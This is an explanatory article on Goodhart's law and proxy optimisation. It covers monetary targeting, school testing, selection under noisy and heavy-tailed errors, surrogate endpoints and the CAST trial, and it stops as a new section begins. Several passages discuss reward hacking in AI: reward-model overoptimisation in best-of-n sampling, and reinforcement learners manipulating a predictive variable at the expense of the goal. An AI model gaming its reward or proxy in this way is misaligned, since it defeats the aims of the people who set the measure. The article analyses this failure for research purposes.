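# How maximising a measurable proxy can miss the unmeasured causes of an outcome

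## What is a proxy objective, and what can it leave out?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people or machines pursue in place of the result somebody wants. For example, governments pursue growth in national income, and developers train AI systems on a numerical reward. Proxies are common because the results people care about often arrive late or are hard to measure. The way proxies can fail is best known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

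Suppose an education ministry wants pupils to have knowledge and skills five years from now, but judges schools by this year's test marks. Nobody can observe the five-year result in time to decide which schools need help this summer, so the ministry uses the marks as a proxy. The five-year result is itself a simplification, though it is at least definite enough to reason about. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, counts job prospects, life satisfaction, curiosity and informed citizenship among the aims of education, and points out that these often conflict.

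### Goodhart and the money supply

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and several began to target the quantity of money as a more manageable proxy. They could measure it narrowly, as M1, which covers cash and current accounts, or broadly, as M3, which adds other bank deposits, including the large wholesale deposits for which banks compete. Goodhart recalls in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) that each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the authorities had chosen.

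Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, proposed what he called "Goodhart's Law" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. It states that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by anyone who tries to use it for control. He meant it as a throwaway line and has said that it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

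In the British episode, a cause that nobody had put in the equations did much of the damage. Until 1971 the big clearing banks ran a cartel that fixed the rates they charged borrowers and paid depositors. The margin between the two never moved, so economists left it out when they estimated the demand for money (Goodhart, 2014, *Competition and Credit Control*). Then the authorities abolished the cartel, along with ceilings on bank lending. The banks competed for market share by offering depositors higher rates while holding lending rates down, and the margin shrank.

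That mattered because a large company usually has both money on deposit and an unused overdraft, and can pay a bill from either. It runs down its deposit when the margin is wide, but when the margin is narrow it draws on the overdraft and keeps the deposit, so lending and M3 both grow. At times in 1972 and 1973 the margin turned negative, and companies could profit by borrowing money to deposit it again. M3 grew at an annualised rate of almost 30 per cent in the first six banking months of 1973/74, and the forecasters had missed more than a quarter of the increase. Officials intended the Bank's power to call in "special deposits" to deprive banks of funds, but it narrowed the margin further and made the problem worse. Goodhart still holds that much of the growth was artificial and meant little for the real economy. M1 stayed close to what the older equations predicted.

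This episode is a less clear demonstration of the law than its fame suggests. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) dates the first published British target to July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference. Before then, M3 was the official index but not a public commitment. M3 also included the wholesale deposits that banks had begun to bid for, so the end of the cartel would probably have disrupted it whether or not anyone had favoured it. The episode is good evidence that a relationship can depend on something nobody records because it has never varied, but weaker evidence that targeting alone breaks the relationship.

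In mid-1980 the government cut interest rates although the money supply was overshooting its target range, and in 1987 it stopped publishing targets. According to Hotson, who worked at the Bank for most of the period, the British targets were never based on a stable equation and served largely to restrain public spending.

By then economists were asking whether central banks needed to target a monetary aggregate at all. *Overview* (Macfarlane and Stevens, 1989) introduces a conference volume in which one paper examines whether a central bank could instead aim directly at a final objective, such as prices. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992. A bank that hits an inflation target has achieved what it wanted, whereas hitting a money target achieves nothing if the link between money and inflation does not hold. But policy affects prices with long and variable lags, as CERF's *Goodhart's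 Law and Monetary Policy* points out, so a central bank has to forecast inflation a year or two ahead, and such forecasts have often been poor. The bank still uses indicators to make the forecast, but no longer counts a good reading on one of them as success.

### The popular wording, and Campbell's

The best-known version came two decades later, from another field. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern refined the wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. She wrote that once a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more that people expect students to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

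Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, one that the authorities hoped to control and one that they cared about. Strathern's sentence mentions only one quantity, and read literally it implies that any measure used as a target becomes a bad measure. Davies objects in the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* that a thermostat uses room temperature as both a measure and a target, and this doesn't make temperature a bad measure of anything. Smallpox infections, likewise, were a very good measure for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. On this reading, the law is a warning against aiming at something you merely believe to be related to what you want. The objection seems right, but the smallpox example needs a qualification. The number of infections is the outcome, while the number that local officials report is a proxy, and officials who fear blame can leave cases out.

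The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea through evaluating social programmes, arguably before Goodhart, according to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In 1976 he applied this to schools. He wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers are aiming at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and also distort the education itself. The first problem can occur without the second, since a ministry could lose track of how its schools were doing while the teaching stayed as good as ever.

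According to Manheim, Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, whereas Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail when the rules changed.

### Terms

The *outcome* is what the chooser ultimately wants, and the *proxy* is the measurable quantity the chooser pursues in its place. In the school case, the outcome is knowledge after five years and the proxy is this year's marks. Marks are also a *surrogate*, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome, just as doctors may use a blood test in place of survival.

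An *unmeasured cause* is anything that affects the outcome, the proxy or both, but that the people or system optimising the proxy do not record. Examples are whether a pupil reads for pleasure and how many weeks a teacher spent on past papers. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard somebody tries to raise the proxy. A ministry applies far more of it by closing the lowest-scoring tenth of its schools every year than by printing marks in a newsletter.

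The word "failure" covers two results, *shortfall* and *harm*. Suppose later knowledge could be scored on the same 100-point scale as marks, both started at 60, and a campaign raised marks to 70. If later knowledge rises to 63, there is a shortfall, because pupils have gained, but less than the marks suggest. There is also a shortfall if later knowledge reaches 70 but the same effort, aimed directly at the outcome, would have raised it to 75. If later knowledge falls to 57, there is harm, because pursuing the proxy has left the outcome worse than it was at the start. A ministry might sensibly respond to a shortfall by keeping its test and discounting the results, but if the campaign did harm, it would have been better not to run it.

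People can optimise a proxy in two ways. One is *selection*, which means choosing among existing options by their proxy score without changing them. For example, a parent might move house to be near the school with the best marks. Manheim and Garrabrant model selection as a cut-off. Each possible state of the world, s, has a true value G(s) and a measured value M(s), and the chooser accepts only states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, so raising c increases the selection pressure.

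*Intervention* means acting on the world to raise the score, as a ministry does when it pays schools for higher marks. A proxy that works well for selection can work badly for intervention. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding ring sales, which might well predict births a year or so later. A maternity shop could use ring sales to choose a town to open in. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

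### Three diagrams

Researchers often draw causes as arrows between labelled points. Three simple diagrams of this kind show many of the ways a proxy can diverge from an outcome, and each can be illustrated with an example from schools.

A proxy can ignore a cause of the outcome. Later knowledge depends on both the schoolwork that the test covers and the habit of reading for pleasure, but reading doesn't affect the marks. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of this case, the outcome equals the metric plus an ignored cause, X, plus random noise. Ignoring X does not necessarily open a gap between the metric and the outcome. If marks rise by 10 points and reading stays the same, later knowledge also rises by 10, and the only loss is whatever more reading would have added. The problem arises when the push for higher marks reduces X. If extra test practice cuts into reading time and this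 lowers later knowledge by 6 points, the net gain is only 4, which is a shortfall. If it lowers later knowledge by 15 points, pupils end up 5 points worse off, which is harm.

**A cause can raise the proxy without improving the outcome.** Here an arrow runs from exam technique to marks, but none leads on to learning. A pupil who learns to rule out the obviously wrong options in a multiple-choice paper scores higher but knows no more history. Manheim and Garrabrant's starkest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which adds nothing to learning and ruins the grades as a measure of it. The banks' margin in 1973 fits this diagram fairly well, because it drove up M3 while, on Goodhart's account, much of the extra money had little to do with real activity.

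A proxy and an outcome can correlate because they share a cause. Suppose a supportive home improves both a pupil's marks and their later knowledge, but neither marks nor later knowledge affects the other. Marks and later knowledge will correlate across all pupils, perhaps strongly, but not among pupils with equally supportive homes, because the remaining variation in each is independent noise. A university can still do well by selecting on marks, since pupils with high marks tend to come from supportive homes and so to know more later. But if a ministry drills pupils to raise their marks, their homes stay the same, so their later knowledge does not change.

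Manheim gives a classroom example that fits this drawing. A teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Interest in the subject plausibly drives both the asking and the learning. The new rule makes pupils ask more questions without making them more interested, and some of those questions waste needed class time, so the rule can do harm.

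An intervention can also act on the shared cause itself. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who trains the general test-taking skill behind pupils' correlated results on two tests. Scores on both may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because the pupils now differ less in that skill. A weaker correlation therefore doesn't prove that the outcome got worse.

### Four types of failure

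Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which optimisation breaks the link between goal and metric into four types:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores picks out luck and measurement error along with real quality.
- Causal: somebody acts on the system to raise the proxy, and the action itself changes how the proxy relates to the outcome.
- Extremal: pressure carries the proxy to values far from those at which people observed the relationship, and there it no longer holds.
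- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure in ways that break the link.

The types often occur together. Selecting on the proxy is enough to produce the regressional and extremal types, while the causal type requires an intervention. The two authors call only the regressional type unavoidable, since any inexact measure contains some error and a high score is partly due to errors that happen to raise it.

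### Gaming is only one route

Discussions of Goodhart's law usually start with cheating, or *gaming*, which means deliberately raising the proxy by means that the person who set it would not accept as progress. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and that people bred cobras to collect it. Bonus schemes give people an obvious motive for gaming, and so does holding office. Goodhart remarks that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore it when they notice somebody manipulating the figures.

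Test results can mislead even when nobody cheats and every teacher means well. A school's marks depend partly on luck, so parents who choose it after an exceptional year will on average see a more ordinary one. Teachers see test results every term but never see what their former pupils know at twenty, so over the years lessons can drift towards what the test covers without anyone deciding that they should. If one hour of test practice a week helped, the head may reasonably try five, even though no one has checked the effect of that much practice.

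The monetary case involved little cheating either. Companies that borrowed in order to deposit were responding to interest rates, not trying to mislead the Bank of England about the money supply. The economists had reported their equations honestly. Part of the later disappointment may even have come from how countries chose their targets, because the one that best fits past data out of several candidates probably does so partly by chance. Locked exam cupboards and outside markers guard against altered answer sheets, but not against scores raised by luck in one year, or a conscientious teacher giving up the reading hour for revision.

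## Why does the highest-scoring option usually disappoint?

A family that chooses the top-scoring school out of 100 will probably find it worse than its marks suggest, even if no school has cheated, because some of its lead is due to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional failure, and we can calculate its size with simple algebra.

We can write the proxy as M = G + e, where G is the outcome and e is an error. The error is the combined effect of every unmeasured cause that changes the marks without affecting later knowledge, such as an easy paper or a flu outbreak in exam week. We assume for now that G and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so zero represents an average school.

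### Normal errors

Under these assumptions the best guess of the outcome is a fixed fraction, k, of the score:

expected G, given a score of m = k × m, where k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, finds k by calculating the average of G × M in two ways. Since M = G + e and G × e averages zero, the average is Var(G). Since the best guess of G is kM, the average is also k × Var(M), where Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(e). Setting the two equal gives k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

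If the outcome and the error vary equally, k is one half. Neyman imagines 2,000 health programmes, each tested in a trial that is right on average but noisy. A programme that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and on average the other 2 points come from luck.

Suppose there are 100 options and both variances equal 1. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The top option therefore scores about 3.55 on average, and its expected outcome is about 1.77. If an average school gets 60 marks and one unit is 4 marks, the top school scores about 74, but its expected outcome is about 67.

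With 10,000 options, the top draw averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The winner scores about 5.45 and its expected outcome is about 2.72. Compared with 100 options, the expected outcome and the gap between score and outcome have both grown from 1.77 to 2.72. Choosing directly by outcome would have yielded an average of 2.51 from 100 options and 3.85 from 10,000, so choosing by score falls short of that too. Searching more options still improves the expected outcome, but by less and less, because the top of n normal draws rises roughly in line with √(2 ln n).

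### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The errors in an unbiased estimate average to zero, but picking the highest estimate favours options whose value happened to be overestimated.

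In the simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment would be about 2.04. The choice itself loses nothing because the options are equally good, but anyone who has budgeted based on the estimate should expect a shortfall.

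The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, but it shrinks less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their simulation contained an error, and their 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values of the three options are one unit apart. In that case, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

The usual remedy, called shrinkage, is to move each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. Multiplying by k does this. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) evaluated one version at Meta and found that it removed more of the bias than existing methods.

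Shrinking every score by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, so it corrects the forecast without improving the choice. Shrinkage can improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others. In Neyman's second example, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, so k is only one tenth for the noisy half. Nearly all the highest scores come from the noisy trials, but after shrinkage the best ten programmes almost certainly come from the precise ones. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* cautions that this remedy relies on correct prior expectations and noise estimates, and that a very wide search will tend to turn up options for which these are wrong.

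### Disappointment without harm

None of this makes the outcome worse than it was at the start. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* takes up Garrabrant's challenge to build a model where optimising something almost right gives worse results than not optimising at all. This is surprisingly hard, and independent noise of roughly constant size doesn't produce that result. For that case, the essay quotes John Maxwell's advice that "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy".

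If the error in a score is independent of the outcome, pure selection on that score cannot lower the average outcome. For any pass mark, an option with a better outcome needs less help from error to reach it, so better options pass at least as often as worse ones. The options that pass are therefore at least as good on average as the whole set. This holds for any shape of error distribution.

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that harm also requires trade-offs. Suppose the value of a factory's nails depends on their number, size and strength, but the manager counts only the number. This works well for deciding how many machines to run, since machines affect only the number. It works badly for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails by making each one smaller. Even then the outcome may improve, since a mould picked at random might be making uselessly large nails. The risk arises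 when the factory can no longer improve one of the three without reducing another, which economists call being Pareto optimal. A factory in that position that makes too few nails of too high a quality may still gain from making more, but if it keeps increasing the number, it will pass the best balance and do harm.

One reader of the essay proposed a two-dimensional version. Let the outcome be x + y, where only x is measurable and the available options satisfy x² + y² ≤ 2. Maximising x always leads to x = √2 and y = 0, where the outcome is about 1.41. Starting from x = y = 0, the outcome rises from 0, but this is a shortfall because x = y = 1 would have given 2. Starting from x = y = 1, the outcome falls from 2, which is harm.

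### When errors have heavy tails

Large errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed. If the outcome and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to consist of 3 of each than of an error of 6 and an average outcome. An option with a very high score therefore nearly always has an above-average outcome. If the error has a heavy tail, however, the most likely explanation for a very high score can be a single huge error.

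Suppose the outcome is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, so it averages 5. The error is always at least 1, and it exceeds x with probability 1/x², so one error in 100 is larger than 10 and one in 10,000 is larger than 100. For a score m of 11 or more, the expected error is the harmonic mean of m and m − 10, which is 2m(m − 10)/(2m − 10). An option that scores 20 has an expected error of 13.3 and an expected outcome of 6.7. The table gives the median top score for searches of different sizes, and how that score divides on average between outcome and error.

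| Options searched | Top score | Expected error | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 18.0 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 125.2 | 120.0 | 5.2 |

The highest-scoring of 10,000 options owes its high score almost entirely to error, and is barely better than an option picked at random. Choosing the highest-scoring of only ten options would have given a far better outcome. The larger search still does no harm in the strict sense, since the outcome never drops below its starting average of 5.

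El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this happens. They study how score and outcome correlate among the top fraction α of options by score as α shrinks. In the weak form of the law the correlation falls to zero, and in the strong form it becomes negative. For both forms they assume that the error is independent of the outcome and that the error and the outcome each have finite variance. Finite variance requires a tail slightly lighter than the one in the table.

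When the outcome and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and outcome among the top scorers provably falls to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a quarter of the outcome's, the decline matters little until selection is tighter than roughly one in 3,000. The expected outcome keeps rising even after that, so a weak correlation among the top scorers is poor evidence that selection has stopped working.

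They also consider an outcome confined between 0 and 1 with an exponential error, whose tail is heavier than a normal distribution's but not technically heavy-tailed. As the score increases, the expected outcome rises and then levels off. An exponential error that exceeds a threshold does so by the same average amount whatever the threshold, so above a certain score, a higher score gives no further information about the outcome.

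The strong form appears when the outcome is confined in this way and the error follows a power law, as in the table, so that its frequency falls off as some power of its size. When such an error exceeds a threshold, the average excess is proportional to the threshold. With the numbers behind the table, an option with an outcome of 0 needs an error of at least 50 to pass a mark of 50, and errors that large average 100, for an average score of 100. An option with an outcome of 10 needs an error of at least 40, and errors that large average 80, for an average score of 90. Among the options that pass, the worst therefore outscore the best on average. As α shrinks further, the correlation rises back to zero and the average outcome returns to its starting value.

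El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this case: select no more tightly than the top 49 per cent when the correlation between proxy and outcome is 0.9, or about the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. This would be far too cautious if errors were normally distributed. The rule also fails when outcomes vary enormously. If the outcome and the error both follow power laws and the outcome has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1, because an extremely high score usually belongs to an extremely good option. If the error has the heavier tail, the strong form does appear, but in one of their examples it appears only when about one option in four million is selected, whereas the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

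Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved results at the two extremes for broader families of distributions, again with errors independent of the outcome. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the outcome's, the expected outcome of options scoring above the bar returns to the average as the bar rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the outcome has no upper limit, the expected outcome rises without limit. They call the first result "catastrophic", though the expected outcome ends up no worse than that of an option picked at random.

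Heavy tails can also arise when the reader doesn't know how noisy a measurement is. In Neyman's last example, each trial has normal errors, but the reader doesn't know their size and thinks a few trials may be extremely noisy. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8. It falls at higher scores because they mainly suggest that the trial was a noisy one.

### When errors depend on the outcome

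The proof that selection does no harm assumes that the error in an option's estimate is unrelated to its true value. Arbital gives an example where the two are related. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased with normally distributed errors, but about nine times in ten the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions. Choosing the action with the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, while picking at random would lose $5.

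A similar thing can happen in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes many answers to a question and a reward model, a program trained to score answers, picks the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that if the scoring errors are normally distributed and vary most for the worst answers, picking the top scorer from enough answers gives a worse result than picking at random. This is because a wider spread of errors raises the chance of an extreme score more than a higher average does.

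Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the trouble starts. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviation)²)]

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, n* is about 3,000, but if it is 1.5, n* is about 7. The formula gives only a rough crossover point, but the safe size of a search clearly depends heavily on how widely the wrong answers' scores vary, which few people would think to measure.

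El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed the most extreme case, in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the outcome, but their distribution has a heavier tail where the outcome is worse. As selection for high scores becomes stricter, the expected outcome falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat dependence more systematically and redefine the terms. They call the law benign if the correlation among top scorers vanishes while the outcome still approaches its maximum, weak if the outcome stays below a level short of its maximum, and strong if the outcome approaches its minimum. The 2024 paper classified independent power-law errors with a confined outcome as "strong" because the correlation turned negative, but under the new definitions this case is only weak.

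In the first case, the outcome and the error are jointly normal, and the outcome has the larger variance. Raising the pass mark then still raises the expected outcome when the two are dependent, but at a different rate. For a high pass mark m, the expected outcome is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of the outcome and the error and c is their covariance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each extra point on the pass mark raises the expected outcome by about 0.67 if the two are independent, 0.63 if c is 0.25, and 0.75 if c is −0.25.

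In the second case, the outcome follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when the outcome is small. Selecting for higher scores then pushes the expected outcome towards zero, its minimum. For example, with parameters b = 3 and η = 1, options scoring above 20 have an expected outcome of about 0.0025, compared with 1 across all options. The expected outcome falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail is not enough to judge the danger when errors and outcomes are linked.

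### Do real errors have heavy tails?

There is little direct evidence, and most of it concerns reward models. Kwa and colleagues had two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, score 30,000 strings of random text. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 passages written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for text that Starling would overrate raised its reward only from an average of about 0.33 to 2.24. These tests measured scores rather than errors, but it would be unusual for a score to have a light tail if the error in it had a heavy one.

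Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that optimising a proxy will improve the outcome. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen the outcome fall when they optimised small reward models hard. Kwa and colleagues point out that this should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the outcome, and they suspect that the errors depend on it.

Gui and colleagues looked for the downturn in public data covering five kinds of task and many reward models. They found few failures among the top scorers, all of them in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they showed one reward model the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was about six percentage points lower at 256. With the questions included, accuracy peaked at 64 and showed no statistically reliable decline.

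*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim goes beyond the theorems, which show that harm is possible under particular kinds of dependence but not that those kinds are common. The second claim is right about searches larger than any yet tried, but within the range that people have tested, the breaking point can be found.

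Checking the tail of the errors requires a sample of options with measurements of both the proxy and the outcome. The error for each option is the difference between the two. One can then plot the logarithm of the share of errors larger than x against x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail curves downwards ever more steeply, and a heavy tail flattens out. Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which measures how far the largest values spread out beyond a cut-off. Its value stabilises if the tail follows a power law.

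It is often simpler to skip the tail and compare the average outcome of the top-scoring tenth of options with that of the top hundredth. Gui and colleagues use a version of this on half the data to set a limit on the number of candidates, then test the limit on the other half to guard against chance patterns. Comparing outcomes also picks up errors that depend on the outcome, which a plot of the errors alone can miss.

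Either check can miss a fault if the sample is too small. The public data that Gui and colleagues used had 32 answers to each question. A fault confined to the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until someone searches about 1,000 candidates, so a pool of 32 would show little sign of it.

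## When does a good predictor make a bad target?

Past data show how marks and later knowledge varied together when marks changed for the usual reasons. If a ministry pays schools for higher marks, it adds a new cause of changes in marks, and the old pattern may then predict later knowledge poorly.

Causal notation distinguishes observing a proxy's value from setting it. E[G | M = m] is the average outcome among cases where the proxy equals m, and E[G | do(M = m)] is the average outcome if someone sets the proxy to m. The first quantity is enough for prediction, but choosing a target requires the second, which can differ from the first in size or even in direction. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure causal. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how it could arise in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which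 actions earn a reward. If a variable predicts the goal when left alone but does not reliably cause it, the program may learn to manipulate the variable and do worse at the goal.

Even the second quantity can mislead, because people can rarely set a proxy directly. They take some action that changes it, such as giving a drug, and the action may have other effects.

### The arrhythmia trial

Some heart attack survivors have frequent premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, so suppressing them with drugs looked like a sensible way to save lives. A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients to find out whether any could suppress the beats safely. It led to the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which enrolled its first patients in 1987 and tested whether suppressing the beats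 reduces deaths.

According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an official summary of the design, patients needed at least six premature beats an hour on a portable recorder, a weakened heart, and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly, and only patients whose premature beats fell by at least 80 per cent and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90 per cent went on to the main trial. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this stage by the end of March 1989. The trial then assigned them at random to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

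This was a demanding test of the marker because a drug had already suppressed premature beats in every patient in the main trial. A failure to suppress these beats therefore could not explain a disappointing result.

The investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide in 1989, when 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives a fuller count after an average follow-up of ten months and breaks the deaths down by cause.

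| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs therefore caused almost five extra deaths for every 100 patients. Most were deaths from arrhythmia, which the treatment was meant to prevent. The investigators continued testing moricizine against placebo in a second trial, but stopped that early too because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

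Other early measurements would have given little warning, because fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and several other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups. The 1991 report concluded that the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown.

The drugs raised the death rate, so they must have affected patients in some way that the count of premature beats did not measure. Premature beats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, much as high marks can be a sign of a supportive home, but that alone would not explain the extra deaths. If the drugs had only suppressed a sign, the two groups would have died at about the same rate.

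### Two lives saved and three lost

A made-up drug shows how this can happen even when the marker is a real cause of death. Suppose patients with an abnormal marker have a 15 per cent risk of dying within a year, and patients with a normal marker have a 5 per cent risk. Without treatment, half the patients have an abnormal marker, so 10 in every 100 die. The drug cuts the share with an abnormal marker from 50 to 30 per cent. If the drug had no other effect, 8 in every 100 would die instead of 10.

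But the drug also damages the liver, which nobody in the trial monitors, and this adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk. The number of deaths is then 11. Anybody watching the marker would expect two fewer deaths per 100 patients, when in fact there is one more. In general,

total effect = (effect of drug on marker × effect of marker on outcome) + effect by other routes

which here is −2 + 3 = +1. Had the liver damage cost one life instead of three, there would have been 9 deaths, a shortfall of one life against what the marker implied. The same marker can thus produce either failure, depending on a quantity that the marker does not measure.

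The marker still predicts death well among treated patients. Of those with an abnormal marker, 18 per cent die, compared with 8 per cent of those with a normal one. The difference is also 10 points among untreated patients, so a doctor who checked whether the marker still predicted death would find nothing wrong. The doctor would find the problem only by comparing death rates among treated and untreated patients with the same marker reading, which requires records of deaths in both groups.

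Whether improving a proxy further makes the outcome worse depends on how the side effect grows. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which discusses cancer trials, contrasts a risk of lethal toxicity that is independent of the surrogate with one that rises along with the benefit. If liver damage always kills three patients, a stronger drug that saves five through its effect on the marker still saves two on net, and a larger improvement in the marker would save more. If the damage instead kills 1.5 patients for every one saved, the stronger drug kills 7.5 and saves five, and each further improvement in the marker increases the net harm.

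The arrhythmia trial measured only the total effect. The excess of almost five deaths per 100 would be the same whether the drugs saved nobody and killed five or saved two and killed seven. The trial was decisive evidence against the drugs, but much weaker evidence against the idea that suppressing premature beats could help if a drug did nothing else.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this kind of reversal a surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet formal criteria statisticians had already proposed. Knowing the direction of both links is therefore not enough to predict whether the treatment will improve or worsen the outcome.

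*Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes the paradox more broadly, requiring only that the surrogate and the outcome be strongly correlated. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists three situations in which it can occur. The drug that damages the liver is an example of one, in which the treatment's direct effect on the outcome opposes its effect through the surrogate.

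A good predictor can also make a bad target when a hidden common cause affects both the predictor and the outcome. Suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail, but nobody records which. Four in five robust patients have a high level of some vitamin, compared with one in five frail patients. At low vitamin levels, 5 per cent of robust patients and 25 per cent of frail patients die, and a high level adds 2 percentage points to either risk. Overall, 11 in 100 patients with high levels die, compared with 21 in 100 with low levels. A hospital that raised everyone to a high level might hope for deaths to fall from 16 per 100 patients to 11, but they would rise to 17. This counts as a paradox on VanderWeele's description but not on Chen and colleagues', because the vitamin itself does harm.

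In the remaining situation, a treatment improves the surrogate in some patients, but the surrogate affects the outcome mainly in others. This can happen without a side effect or a hidden common cause. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, everyone does better with a normal marker. A drug corrects an abnormal marker in 60 of them, which lowers each one's risk of death by 5 percentage points and prevents three deaths. It disturbs a normal marker in the other 40, which raises each one's risk by 20 points and causes eight deaths. The drug improves the marker on average, but five more patients die.

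A larger trial that measured only the marker would not reveal any of these problems, because it would only estimate the drug's effect on the marker more precisely. Better theory may help. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that rule out the paradox and involve only observed data, unlike earlier conditions, which could not be tested.

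### When the proxy has a cause of its own

In the arrhythmia trial, the proxy misled because the treatment also affected the outcome in ways the proxy didn't capture. A proxy can also mislead when something other than the outcome influences it, as happened on a large scale with an American algorithm for choosing patients.

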